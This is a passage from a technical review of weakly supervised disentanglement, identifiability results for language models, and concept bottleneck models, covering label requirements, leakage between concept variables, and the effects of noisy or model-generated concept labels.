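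The experiments also showed that a model can satisfy a loss without achieving the purpose of that loss. Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended, but for most methods it made the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. An anchor loss could fail similarly if it acted on activations before normalisation but people later read the normalised activations. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that metrics do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

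### Training with a hundred labels

The theorem does not apply once some images are labelled with the values of their factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues tested how many of these labels are needed. They labelled 100 or 1,000 images in each of four data sets and trained over 52,000 models. A hundred images made up 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set.

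They used the labels in two ways. In the first, they trained 36 models without labels and then used the labelled images only to compute a metric and select the best model. In the second, they added a supervised term to the VAE's loss:

R = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ))]

Here yᵢ is the value of factor i scaled between 0 and 1, rᵢ is the i-th coordinate of the encoder's mean, and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). For a label of 0.8, the term is smallest at r = 1.39, where σ(r) = 0.8. Nine tenths of the labels were used in this loss, and the rest were used to select among the trained models.

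This auxiliary loss has no trainable head between the coordinate and the label, so it determines which coordinate represents which factor, much as an anchor loss determines which direction represents which concept. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled images.

The table shows how often training on the labels of 100 images beat using those labels only for selection. Each trial used a randomly drawn metric and data set.

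| Labels | Defect | Training beat selection |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 70.5% |
| Binned | At most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Noisy | 10% chance that a value is random | 67.5% |
| Partial | Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

Both approaches in each row used labels with the same defect, so these rates do not measure how much harm the defect did. Measuring that requires comparing the disentanglement scores directly, and Locatello and colleagues found that imprecise labels did not lower them significantly. Selection was slightly more robust to imprecise labels than the training loss, especially with only 100 labels. But the noise was mild. A random value is sometimes right by chance, so for a factor with four equally likely values only 7.5% of the labels would be wrong. The errors also had no pattern that a network could learn, unlike those of a keyword search that always mistakes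 debts for the colour red.

Partial labels are the closest match to a language model, where most concepts will have no label. With 100 labelled images, training on partial labels was no better than selecting with them, but with 1,000 it did better in 62.6% of trials. However, the metrics average over all factors, including the unlabelled ones, so we can't tell from them how well training placed the two labelled factors. To disentangle every factor, the researchers recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

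The supervised term also depends on the order of a factor's values. It treats a label of 0.8 as closer to 1 than to 0, which makes sense for size but not for arbitrary codes. When the researchers scrambled the order, performance fell substantially. For the β-VAE with 100 labels and selection by MIG, training on labels did better in 53.9% of comparisons with the correct order and 33.9% with a scrambled order. A yes-or-no concept such as "red" avoids this problem, but a graded label for formality would need a sensible scale.

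### Pairs of examples as a weaker signal

Finding two related examples is sometimes easier than labelling one. For instance, an object may move between consecutive frames of a video while its colour and the lighting stay the same. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that such pairs can replace labels even if nobody records which factors changed.

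The size and colour example shows why pairs help. Two pictures that differ only in colour have the same s, so only one true factor changes between them, but both mixed factors, a and b, change. If a model must represent each pair with as few changed coordinates as the true process used, it can no longer use the mixed factors.

This rests on an identifiability theorem. Hidden factors are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, apart from some stated ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs determine the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly non-linear, rescaling of each. They assume that the factors are continuous and independent, that the generator is smooth and invertible, and that the number of changed factors is fixed and known. The set of shared factors must also vary enough between pairs that, for any factor, there are sometimes two pairs whose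 sets overlap only in that factor.

The practical method does not require the number of changed factors. For each pair, it encodes both images and computes the KL divergence between the two encodings at every coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and averages the two encodings at every coordinate below the threshold. With divergences of 0.02, 0.10, 1.90 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.96, so the method treats the third coordinate as changed and averages the other three. In experiments on five data sets, 6,000 models trained with this weak supervision clearly outperformed 9,000 unsupervised models. The method worked better when fewer factors changed between the images.

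Incomplete information about the image pairs could hurt performance. An older method takes as input which factor changed between two images and assumes that all the others stayed the same. When other factors had also changed, it forced the images to share coordinates that should have differed, and it performed worse. The same risk arises when a training method treats a missing label as proof that the concept is absent.

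Pairs also don't determine the order of the coordinates. They can give colour its own coordinate, but someone still has to find out which one. Putting "red" in a place chosen beforehand requires at least some supervision that specifies the concept.

### What labels for one concept guarantee

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with a factor if fixing the coordinate also fixes the factor, whatever the values of the other coordinates. It is restricted to a factor if changing the coordinate, with the others held fixed, leaves every other factor unchanged. A coordinate disentangles a factor when it has both properties.

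Suppose that objects are large or small and red or blue, with all four combinations equally common, and that every image has a correct label for size. A model could use these two coordinates:

| Object | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | +1 | +1 |
| Large blue | +1 | −1 |
| Small red | −1 | −1 |
| Small blue | −1 | +1 |

The coordinate u matches every size label and determines the size, so it is consistent with size. But changing u from +1 to −1 while w stays at +1 turns a large red object into a small blue one, so u is not restricted to size. Changing w while u stays fixed changes only the colour, so w is restricted to colour, but it is not consistent with colour because w alone does not determine it.

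Perfect labels for one factor therefore do not guarantee that intervening on its coordinate leaves the other factors unchanged. Shu and colleagues proved this in general. Labels for a factor, pairs of examples known to share its value, and pairs labeled by which example has more of it all guarantee consistency. None of them guarantees restrictiveness, which requires pairs that differ only in that factor. However, if every factor has a consistent coordinate, the whole representation is disentangled.

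If a direction meant for "red" in a language model lacks consistency, other directions also help determine whether the model represents something as red, so suppressing the intended direction would leave part of the concept behind. If it lacks restrictiveness, suppressing it would disturb other concepts. Labelled passages directly address only consistency. Sentences that differ in a single word, such as "a red door" and "a blue door", would help with restrictiveness.

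The pairs need not differ only in the concept. Shu and colleagues proved that training on one set of pairs that changes colour and size, and another that changes colour and shape, guarantees restrictiveness for colour alone. So a text rewrite that alters the concept and something else could still be useful, provided that the other change differs between sets.

These guarantees assume that the model exactly reproduces the distribution of the supervised data, so they don't establish how many labels are enough or how many can be wrong. In practice, the results were better than guaranteed, because the two properties were strongly correlated across 864 models, each trained to secure only one of them. This correlation must have come from the models' inductive biases, though Shu and colleagues leave open why it is so strong.

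### From simple images to language models

The image experiments had several advantages that language-model pretraining lacks. One of the data sets, Shapes3D, has six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and type, and the viewing angle. The experimenters knew all six and could vary each independently. In the comparison of unsupervised methods, the VAEs had ten coordinates, more than enough to give each factor its own. A language model must represent an unknown number of concepts, possibly more than it has dimensions, and many occur together.

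The label counts are the result that applies least well to text. Every labelled image provided information about every labelled factor, because every object has a size and a colour. But a concept that occurs in 1% of passages would appear on average once in a random sample of 100, so getting 50 positive examples would take about 5,000 random labels. A labeller could search for likely cases instead, but its choices would bias the sample. The number and variety of positive examples probably matter more than the percentage of the corpus that is labelled.

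The reason for using labels carries over to language models much better, because where a concept ends up in a language model also depends on chance in the training run. A test of concept placement should therefore repeat the training with several seeds, although this takes a lot of compute for large models. Any reserved set of labels can be used both to choose among the runs and to evaluate them, as long as each use has its own examples.

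Correlated concepts pose a further difficulty. Legal documents tend to be formal, so "legal" and "formal tone" should be active together more often than by chance. A loss that demands statistically independent coordinates would conflict with this correlation. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) notes that enforcing independence when the labelled variables are correlated makes the model worse. But directions can be perpendicular without the activations along them being independent. If formal legal passages have the activation (1, 1) and casual passages about other subjects have (0, 0), the two components are perfectly correlated even though their axes are perpendicular. An anchor loss can therefore give correlated concepts separate directions without forcing their activations to be uncorrelated.

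Recent theory replaces the assumption of statistical independence with assumptions about how factors affect the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) allows dependent factors and needs no labels if small changes in different factors move the output in perpendicular directions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives identifiability from how each factor acts on the output. These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they rule out the alternative generators it relies on. But such conditions are hard to check for text, which consists of discrete tokens. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) brings results of this type under common theorems. It leaves weak supervision to future work but notes that supervision often makes much more general models identifiable.

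### Identifiability in language models

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) provides the most relevant theoretical result for next-token prediction. It models concepts as hidden variables that together generate the text and may influence one another in any way. Under its conditions, a language model's representations are approximately a linear transformation of the logarithm of the concepts' probabilities given the context. This would explain why linear probes often work. But the transformation is unknown, so the result does not determine where each concept is located, and labels could still do so.

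Separating concepts without labels requires stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features sought by sparse autoencoders are identifiable if few are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that directions in large language models likely have to overlap substantially, so different combinations of features can produce the same activation. It reports that fine-tuning a model jointly with a sparse autoencoder, while keeping the autoencoder's directions perpendicular, makes the features recoverable. Like supervision during pretraining, this would make the model's concepts identifiable by changing the model, but it does not set in advance which concept each direction represents.

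The model's own behaviour can also supply a weak signal. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues group prompts by how the model responds. They assume that, for each concept, there are two groups between which only that concept has to change, and that concepts affect the log-odds of each response linearly. Together these assumptions identify the concepts up to order and scale. On artificial data with two linearly mixed factors, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.99, against 0.76 for an autoencoder without the constraint. The artificial tests had only two or three factors, and someone would again have to work out which concept each recovered factor represents.

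Behaviour alone does not determine a direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a simple argument that applies to small interventions. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to an activation, adding v to that activation changes the scores by about Jv. Adding any vector n with Jn = 0 to v leaves this effect unchanged, so v and v + n cannot be told apart from the outputs. In the paper's test on two language models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the measured traits by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

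That experiment is weaker than the argument. Similar results from v and v + n do not show that v is unimportant, because v + n still contains all of v and a random direction in a large space usually has little effect. In another comparison, two steering vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54 but nearly equal effects, which could also happen if neither vector changed the text much. The argument also applies to a direction fixed in advance. A successful intervention along v does not prove that the model represents the concept exactly along v.

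Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well probes and sparse autoencoders recover correlated concepts. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science as the subject, and trained both methods on the activations of two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes' agreement with the true concepts stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, but they still outperformed the sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. Labels are therefore worth using when the concepts of interest are known beforehand.

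Most autoencoder features were sensitive to a single concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and it generally took about ten to recover it fully. Steering the features was less selective than their sensitivity suggests. Mueller and colleagues divided a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the values of all the other concepts. The average ratios for different autoencoders and models were between 0.25 and 0.84. The side effects were widespread, but a ratio below 1 does not mean that any one of the other values changed more than the target, because the sum covers seven to nine of them. Each feature affected unrelated concepts on its own, even when it responded to only one concept in the input. Interactions between features were not the cause, since steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, unlike the pairs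 of vectors that Hewitt had constructed by optimisation.

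## Concept bottlenecks: routing predictions through labelled concepts

Labels can tie a coordinate to a concept, but the rest of the network may still not use that coordinate and may predict from others instead. A concept bottleneck prevents this by placing a layer of labelled concept variables between the input and the prediction, with no path around it. Any information the model uses then has to pass through a variable named after a concept.

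### How the model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. One network, g, maps an input x to k numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. A second, usually much smaller network, f, maps those numbers to a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). To convert an existing network, one resizes a layer to k neurons and adds a loss that trains each neuron to match one concept's label. Training therefore requires triples (x, c, y) of an input, its concept labels and the correct answer.

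There are two losses to minimise, one for the concepts and one for the answer, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to the answers, with the true concept labels as f's input. At test time, f receives g's predictions instead. Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training fits both networks at once by minimising

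L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The second term is an auxiliary loss that determines which neuron represents which concept, as the supervised term does in the VAE experiments. With λ near zero, joint training gives an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. The task gradient reaches g only in joint training.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a model decides whether a photo shows a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest. It has two concept variables, and f computes

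score = 3 × red + 1 × crest − 2

before converting the score to a probability with the logistic function σ. For a photo taken in deep shade, g predicts 0.2 for "red" and 0.9 for "crest". The score is 0.6 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the model's answer is "not a cardinal". A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is red sets the first variable to 1. The score rises to 3 + 0.9 − 2 = 1.9 and the probability to 0.87, and the answer changes to "cardinal".

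An auxiliary head does not allow this, because the prediction does not depend on its output.

In Koh and colleagues' bird models with sequential or joint training, f took unbounded scores as input instead of probabilities. This made concepts harder to correct, because no particular score corresponds to a true label of 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's score to its 95th percentile in the training data if the concept was present and to its 5th percentile if it was absent.

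### Results on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. For the X-rays, the model predicted arthritis severity on a four-level scale, using ten signs, such as bone spurs, as concepts. For the bird photos, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The image networks date from 2020 and were trained on complete sets of labels, so the comparison between training methods is more useful today than the scores.

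| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Auxiliary concept loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on X-rays. On birds, it raised the error by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other two methods. Using the same labels in an auxiliary loss instead lowered the error, so the labels helped, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing every prediction through the labelled concepts.

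The concepts were also easier to read from the bottlenecks, which mispredicted 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird attributes, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were corrected, the independently trained model benefited most, because its f had been trained on true concept labels. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, because the model's concept variables did not match their labels closely enough for f to use the true values correctly.

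Concept labels can partly replace other training data. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the ordinary network. To explain such gains, Koh and colleagues analysed a linear model with d inputs and k concepts. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

(σ_Y² k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.10. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5, so much of the guaranteed advantage disappears.

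The annotators' original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, then every crow is, even one whose wings are out of sight. This reduces 1.3 million labels to 22,400 species-level ones. The results therefore show how a bottleneck performs with consistent labels, but not how well it handles raw ones.

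### Leakage

A concept variable can carry information beyond its label, which is called leakage. Suppose g outputs 0.95 for "red" on cardinals and 0.80 on scarlet tanagers, another red species. Both values round to 1, so both count as correct. But f can separate the species by whether the value is above 0.9. If a person corrects a tanager's value from 0.80 to 1, f would then predict "cardinal", even though the correction ought to change almost nothing.

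Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the problem by reducing the bottleneck to a single concept. A model given only one true sign of arthritis predicted the grade poorly, as expected, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the sign. Joint bottlenecks with one variable had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint bottleneck with all ten. Each single variable evidently carried most of the information the model used to predict the grade, regardless of which concept it was labelled as.

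Joint training encourages leakage because the task gradient rewards any useful information in ĉ, but leakage also occurs when g is trained without the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze g and trained f to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were always "no", so a model given only these labels could do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy. Their model reached 69%. The probability that g assigns to "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from g's decision boundary, and this distance differs between a 9 and a 1 even though neither is a 4.

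Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to predict whether at least two were true. The first two concepts determine the answer when they agree; otherwise, it depends on the third. A model with the true values of only the first two can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.) A joint bottleneck with variables for just those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its variables also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

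In Shu and colleagues' terms, a leaky variable may be consistent with its concept but is not restricted to it. This limits what a bottleneck guarantees about where concepts are represented. The prediction passes through the variable named "red", but that variable may also represent other things.

Rounding the concept variables to 0 or 1 removes much of the hidden signal. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. The model was highly accurate with unrounded values, which could only be due to leakage, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the values were rounded. But rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, and it doesn't remove all the leakage when there are many variables. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, made by dividing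 the input space at random, can reveal a lot about the data.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

If the labelled concepts do not carry enough information for the task, one remedy is to add a side channel, a path from the input to the prediction that bypasses them. In a hybrid bottleneck, the side channel consists of extra unlabelled units beside the labelled ones. These units recover accuracy, but Koh and colleagues warned that they may also carry information about the labelled concepts. Editing a labelled concept would then leave some of its original information still affecting the prediction.

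Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit to their two-concept bottleneck, but the unit did not consistently represent the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the other two. Concept whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated, did not stop leakage either, because two uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector instead of a single number. For concept i, the network computes one vector cᵢ⁺ for "present", another cᵢ⁻ for "absent", and a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

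ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

If c⁺ = (1.0, 0.4), c⁻ = (0, 0.2) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (0.1, 0.22). If a person knows the concept is present, they can set p to 1, and f then receives c⁺, which is (1.0, 0.4). Training replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time so that f learns to respond to such corrections.

On several tasks these models matched or beat ordinary networks. With only six labelled attributes for a face-recognition task with 256 classes, they were about 5 points more accurate than a network without concept labels. Corrections also improved their accuracy, whereas corrections to a hybrid bottleneck had little effect, presumably because f had learned to rely on the unlabelled units.

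But the vectors c⁺ and c⁻ both depend on the input. For a cardinal c⁺ might be (1.0, 0.4) and for a tanager (1.0, 0.9), so f can still tell the species apart after someone sets "red" to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw something similar in their own model, where the vectors for "has white wings" clustered by species among birds that had white wings. They also trained on 28 of the 112 bird attributes and then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from the bottleneck. It was 94.3% accurate with concept embeddings and 91.8% with a hybrid bottleneck. They take this as evidence that the embeddings are more interpretable, but it is also evidence that each concept's vectors contain a lot of information about other attributes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to remove one concept and leave the rest.

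### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned leakage into two scores based on mutual information, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it as

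CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the answer. If the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the true label for "red" reveals 0.3 bits of it and the predicted value reveals 0.5 bits, the score is 0.2. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess for pairs of concepts. It compares I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) with I(cᵢ; cⱼ), so two concepts that truly go together, such as "legal" and "formal tone", don't count as leaking merely because they are correlated.

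Parisini and colleagues report that the scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct their concepts. They trace leakage to four main causes: overly expressive concept representations, incomplete concept sets, an unsuitable f and too little weight on the concept loss. Concept embeddings are overly expressive by design, and Parisini and colleagues conclude that these embeddings favour accuracy over interpretability instead of escaping the trade-off. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information, so comparing scores across papers needs care.

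*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four architectures, with one training run each.

| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embeddings leaked almost twice as much as the plain bottleneck. The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so training doesn't push it to encode extra information in them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

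### Training with fewer labels

The strict design needs a label for every concept on every example. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) describes this requirement as a drawback that its anchor loss avoids. Researchers working on concept bottlenecks have tried to reduce the labelling work by leaving some concepts unlabelled, as hybrid models do, or by having another model supply the labels.

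Post-hoc bottlenecks start from a finished network and use concept activation vectors to read concepts from it. Label-free bottlenecks get their concept labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, compared both on the bird photos. The post-hoc bottleneck identified the species correctly in 78.4% of photos and the label-free one in 81.0%, against 82.3% for an ordinary network. Avoiding manual labels therefore lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points. It also ties the concepts to what the vision-language model has learned, and CLIP could not produce meaningful concepts for a set of tumour images.

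Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's own method keeps the manual labels but adds two auxiliary losses. One trains an extra head to predict the species from the layer that also feeds the concept predictors. This gives that layer information about the task, although the final prediction still uses only the concepts. The other, called the concept orthogonal loss, compares the layer's activations for pairs of images:

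L = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Here d₁ is the cosine similarity between images with the same label for a concept, and d₂ is the cosine similarity between images with different labels for it. The loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels toward a right angle.

| Model | Birds | Animals | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3% | 96.2% | 51.1% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 95.4% | 49.6% |
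| Concept embeddings | 82.5% | 96.2% | 51.3% |
| Extra species head | 83.6% | 96.6% | 53.4% |
| Extra head and orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 97.0% | 54.2% |

The orthogonal loss also raised the joint bottleneck's accuracy on the bird concepts from 93.2% to 96.4%. The extra head added little computation. An epoch on the bird photos took 61 seconds with it, compared with 57 for the ordinary network and 78 for concept embeddings.

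Despite its name, the orthogonal loss does not give each concept its own direction. A large red bird and a small red bird share one label and differ in another, so the loss both pulls their activations together and pushes them apart. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge this conflict and suggest that the layer responds by forming many sparse features, each for some combination of concepts. The loss also does not determine which directions the layer uses, because it depends only on the angles between activations, and rotating all the activations together preserves those angles.

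The extra head could increase leakage, because it is meant to bring task information into the layer used to predict the concepts. To check this, the researchers rounded the finished model's concept values to 0 or 1. Accuracy on birds fell only from 83.6% to 83.0%, and with the orthogonal loss from 84.1% to 84.0%. The predictions therefore do not depend strongly on fine differences in concept values, like the 0.95 and 0.80 of the red birds. The test is less conclusive about leakage in general, because the pattern of rounded values across 312 concepts can still carry additional information.

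They also tested the effect of faulty concept labels by adding random noise whose strength varied by species group. The full method remained the most accurate, at 72.7%, compared with 71.9% without the orthogonal loss, 71.2% for concept embeddings and 71.0% for the joint bottleneck. But its accuracy fell 11.4 points from a higher starting level, while the joint bottleneck's fell 9.1. The auxiliary losses improved accuracy with and without noise but did not make the model less sensitive to it.

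### Noisy concept labels

The most thorough study of label errors in bottlenecks is by Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used the bird photos and 37,322 images of 50 animal species with 85 attributes. In the main experiments, they flipped each concept label independently with a probability between 0% and 40%, then trained g and f independently, with a linear f.

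| Flipped labels | Bird concepts correct | Bird species correct | Bird species correct after correcting every concept | Animal species correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered performance by 16.6 points on birds but only 1 point on animals. Errors in the species labels did comparatively little harm. When both species and concept labels contained errors, the concept errors alone accounted for almost all of the drop.

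When a concept is rare, random flips corrupt its positive labels more than the flip rate suggests. If an attribute is present in 5% of images and 10% of its labels flip, then 4.5% of all images keep a correct positive label and 9.5% receive a false one, so about two thirds of the positive labels are false. At a flip rate of 40%, 93% of them are false. These percentages do not apply directly to a text labeller that finds only some of the red passages but is usually right when it marks one, because its errors are quite different.

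Interpretability declined too. Park and colleagues measured it with the concept alignment score, which was introduced with concept embeddings. The score measures whether examples with similar representations of a concept share the same true label. On birds, it fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%.

Human corrections could not fully undo the damage from noisy labels. When a person corrects every concept, g no longer matters, so any remaining mistakes come from f, which learned the relation between attributes and species from noisy labels. At 40% noise, a model with every concept corrected was still worse than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections. Mistaken corrections also did more harm to models trained on noisy labels.

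#### Joint training keeps the accuracy and loses the concepts

On birds, noise reduced a jointly trained bottleneck's species accuracy much less than the independent model's, but reduced its concept accuracy more. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%, the joint model's species accuracy fell from 75.2% to 50.1%, while the independent model's fell from 57.7% to 4.0%. The joint model's concept accuracy fell from 85.9% to 57.3%, while the independent model's stayed above 85%. On animals, the joint model still identified 81.7% of the species at 40% noise, although its concept accuracy had dropped to 57.4%.

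Leakage is the likely explanation. When the concept labels don't predict the species well, the task gradient can change the concept variables to encode whatever does. The network still classifies species well, but its "red" variable no longer reliably represents red. Concepts trained with noisy labels alongside a task therefore need to be checked separately, because good task performance can hide this failure.

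#### A few concepts suffer most

Noise harmed some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise reduces its accuracy by more than the average across all concepts. About 23% of the bird concepts were susceptible. At 20% noise, accuracy was 66.5% on these concepts and 99.0% on the rest, and at 40% noise it was 39.6% and 98.6%. The susceptible concepts also mattered most. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in f were all susceptible.

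Park and colleagues suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures the rare ones. Ambiguity alone would not produce an accuracy of 39.6%, which is worse than a coin toss. A model that defaults to predicting "absent" for attributes that are present and identify the species would fit this result. If so, the high overall concept accuracy comes mostly from attributes that a bird lacks, and an average over all concepts is a poor way to judge supervision with noisy labels.

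#### The two-stage remedy

The first stage changes the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly, but requires a second gradient computation per step. In the second stage, when the model is in use, a person corrects the concepts the model is least certain about, measured by the entropy of each prediction. The table gives accuracy on bird species.

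| Flipped labels | Training | No corrections | Five random | Five most uncertain | Ten most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Standard | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| 0% | SAM | 79.0% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| 20% | Standard | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% |
| 20% | SAM | 54.2% | 59.9% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| 40% | Standard | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| 40% | SAM | 5.0% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

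At 20% noise, the combination with five corrections is slightly more accurate than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections, but most of this gain comes from the person's corrections. SAM added 3.9 points at 20% noise, less than the 4.7 it added with clean labels, so on birds it looks more like a generally better optimiser than a specific remedy for noise. It did help the susceptible concepts in particular, raising their accuracy by about 4 points at both 20% and 40% noise. On animals, its benefit to species accuracy grew with the noise, from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 at 40%.

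The corrections assume that someone knows the true value of each uncertain concept in each image. A radiologist may be able to provide these values for one X-ray, but nobody could provide them for every token a language model processes. At 40% noise, neither stage helped much.

Accuracy fell by similar amounts when the errors stayed within groups of related attributes, such as wing colours, or affected neighbouring attributes together. Concept embeddings and three other variants also degraded, with concept accuracy ranging from 60.0% to 85.7% at 40% noise. At 20% noise, SAM raised the concept accuracy of concept embeddings only from 79.2% to 80.0%. A non-linear f made the bottleneck slightly worse at every noise level tested.

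### Labels made by other models

Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to fill in the bird attributes for each species. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time by their similarity measure, yet a bottleneck trained on them still identified 68.5% of the species, compared with 74.3% for human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy much more.

This is probably because ChatGPT labelled species rather than individual photos. If it wrongly lists a species as having yellow wings, every photo of that species carries the same error, and the false attribute still helps to identify the bird. With consistent errors like this, the model can learn a variable that works well for the task but does not mean what its name implies, whereas random errors interfere with learning.

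*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) studies bottlenecks labelled by large general-purpose models, and argues that predicting concepts accurately is not enough to establish what their variables mean. In one example, the variable for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model classify a person as male. To test for such leakage, the paper ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer. It then trains one classifier on the true values of the few most weakly correlated concepts and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the predicted values must contain information beyond those concepts.

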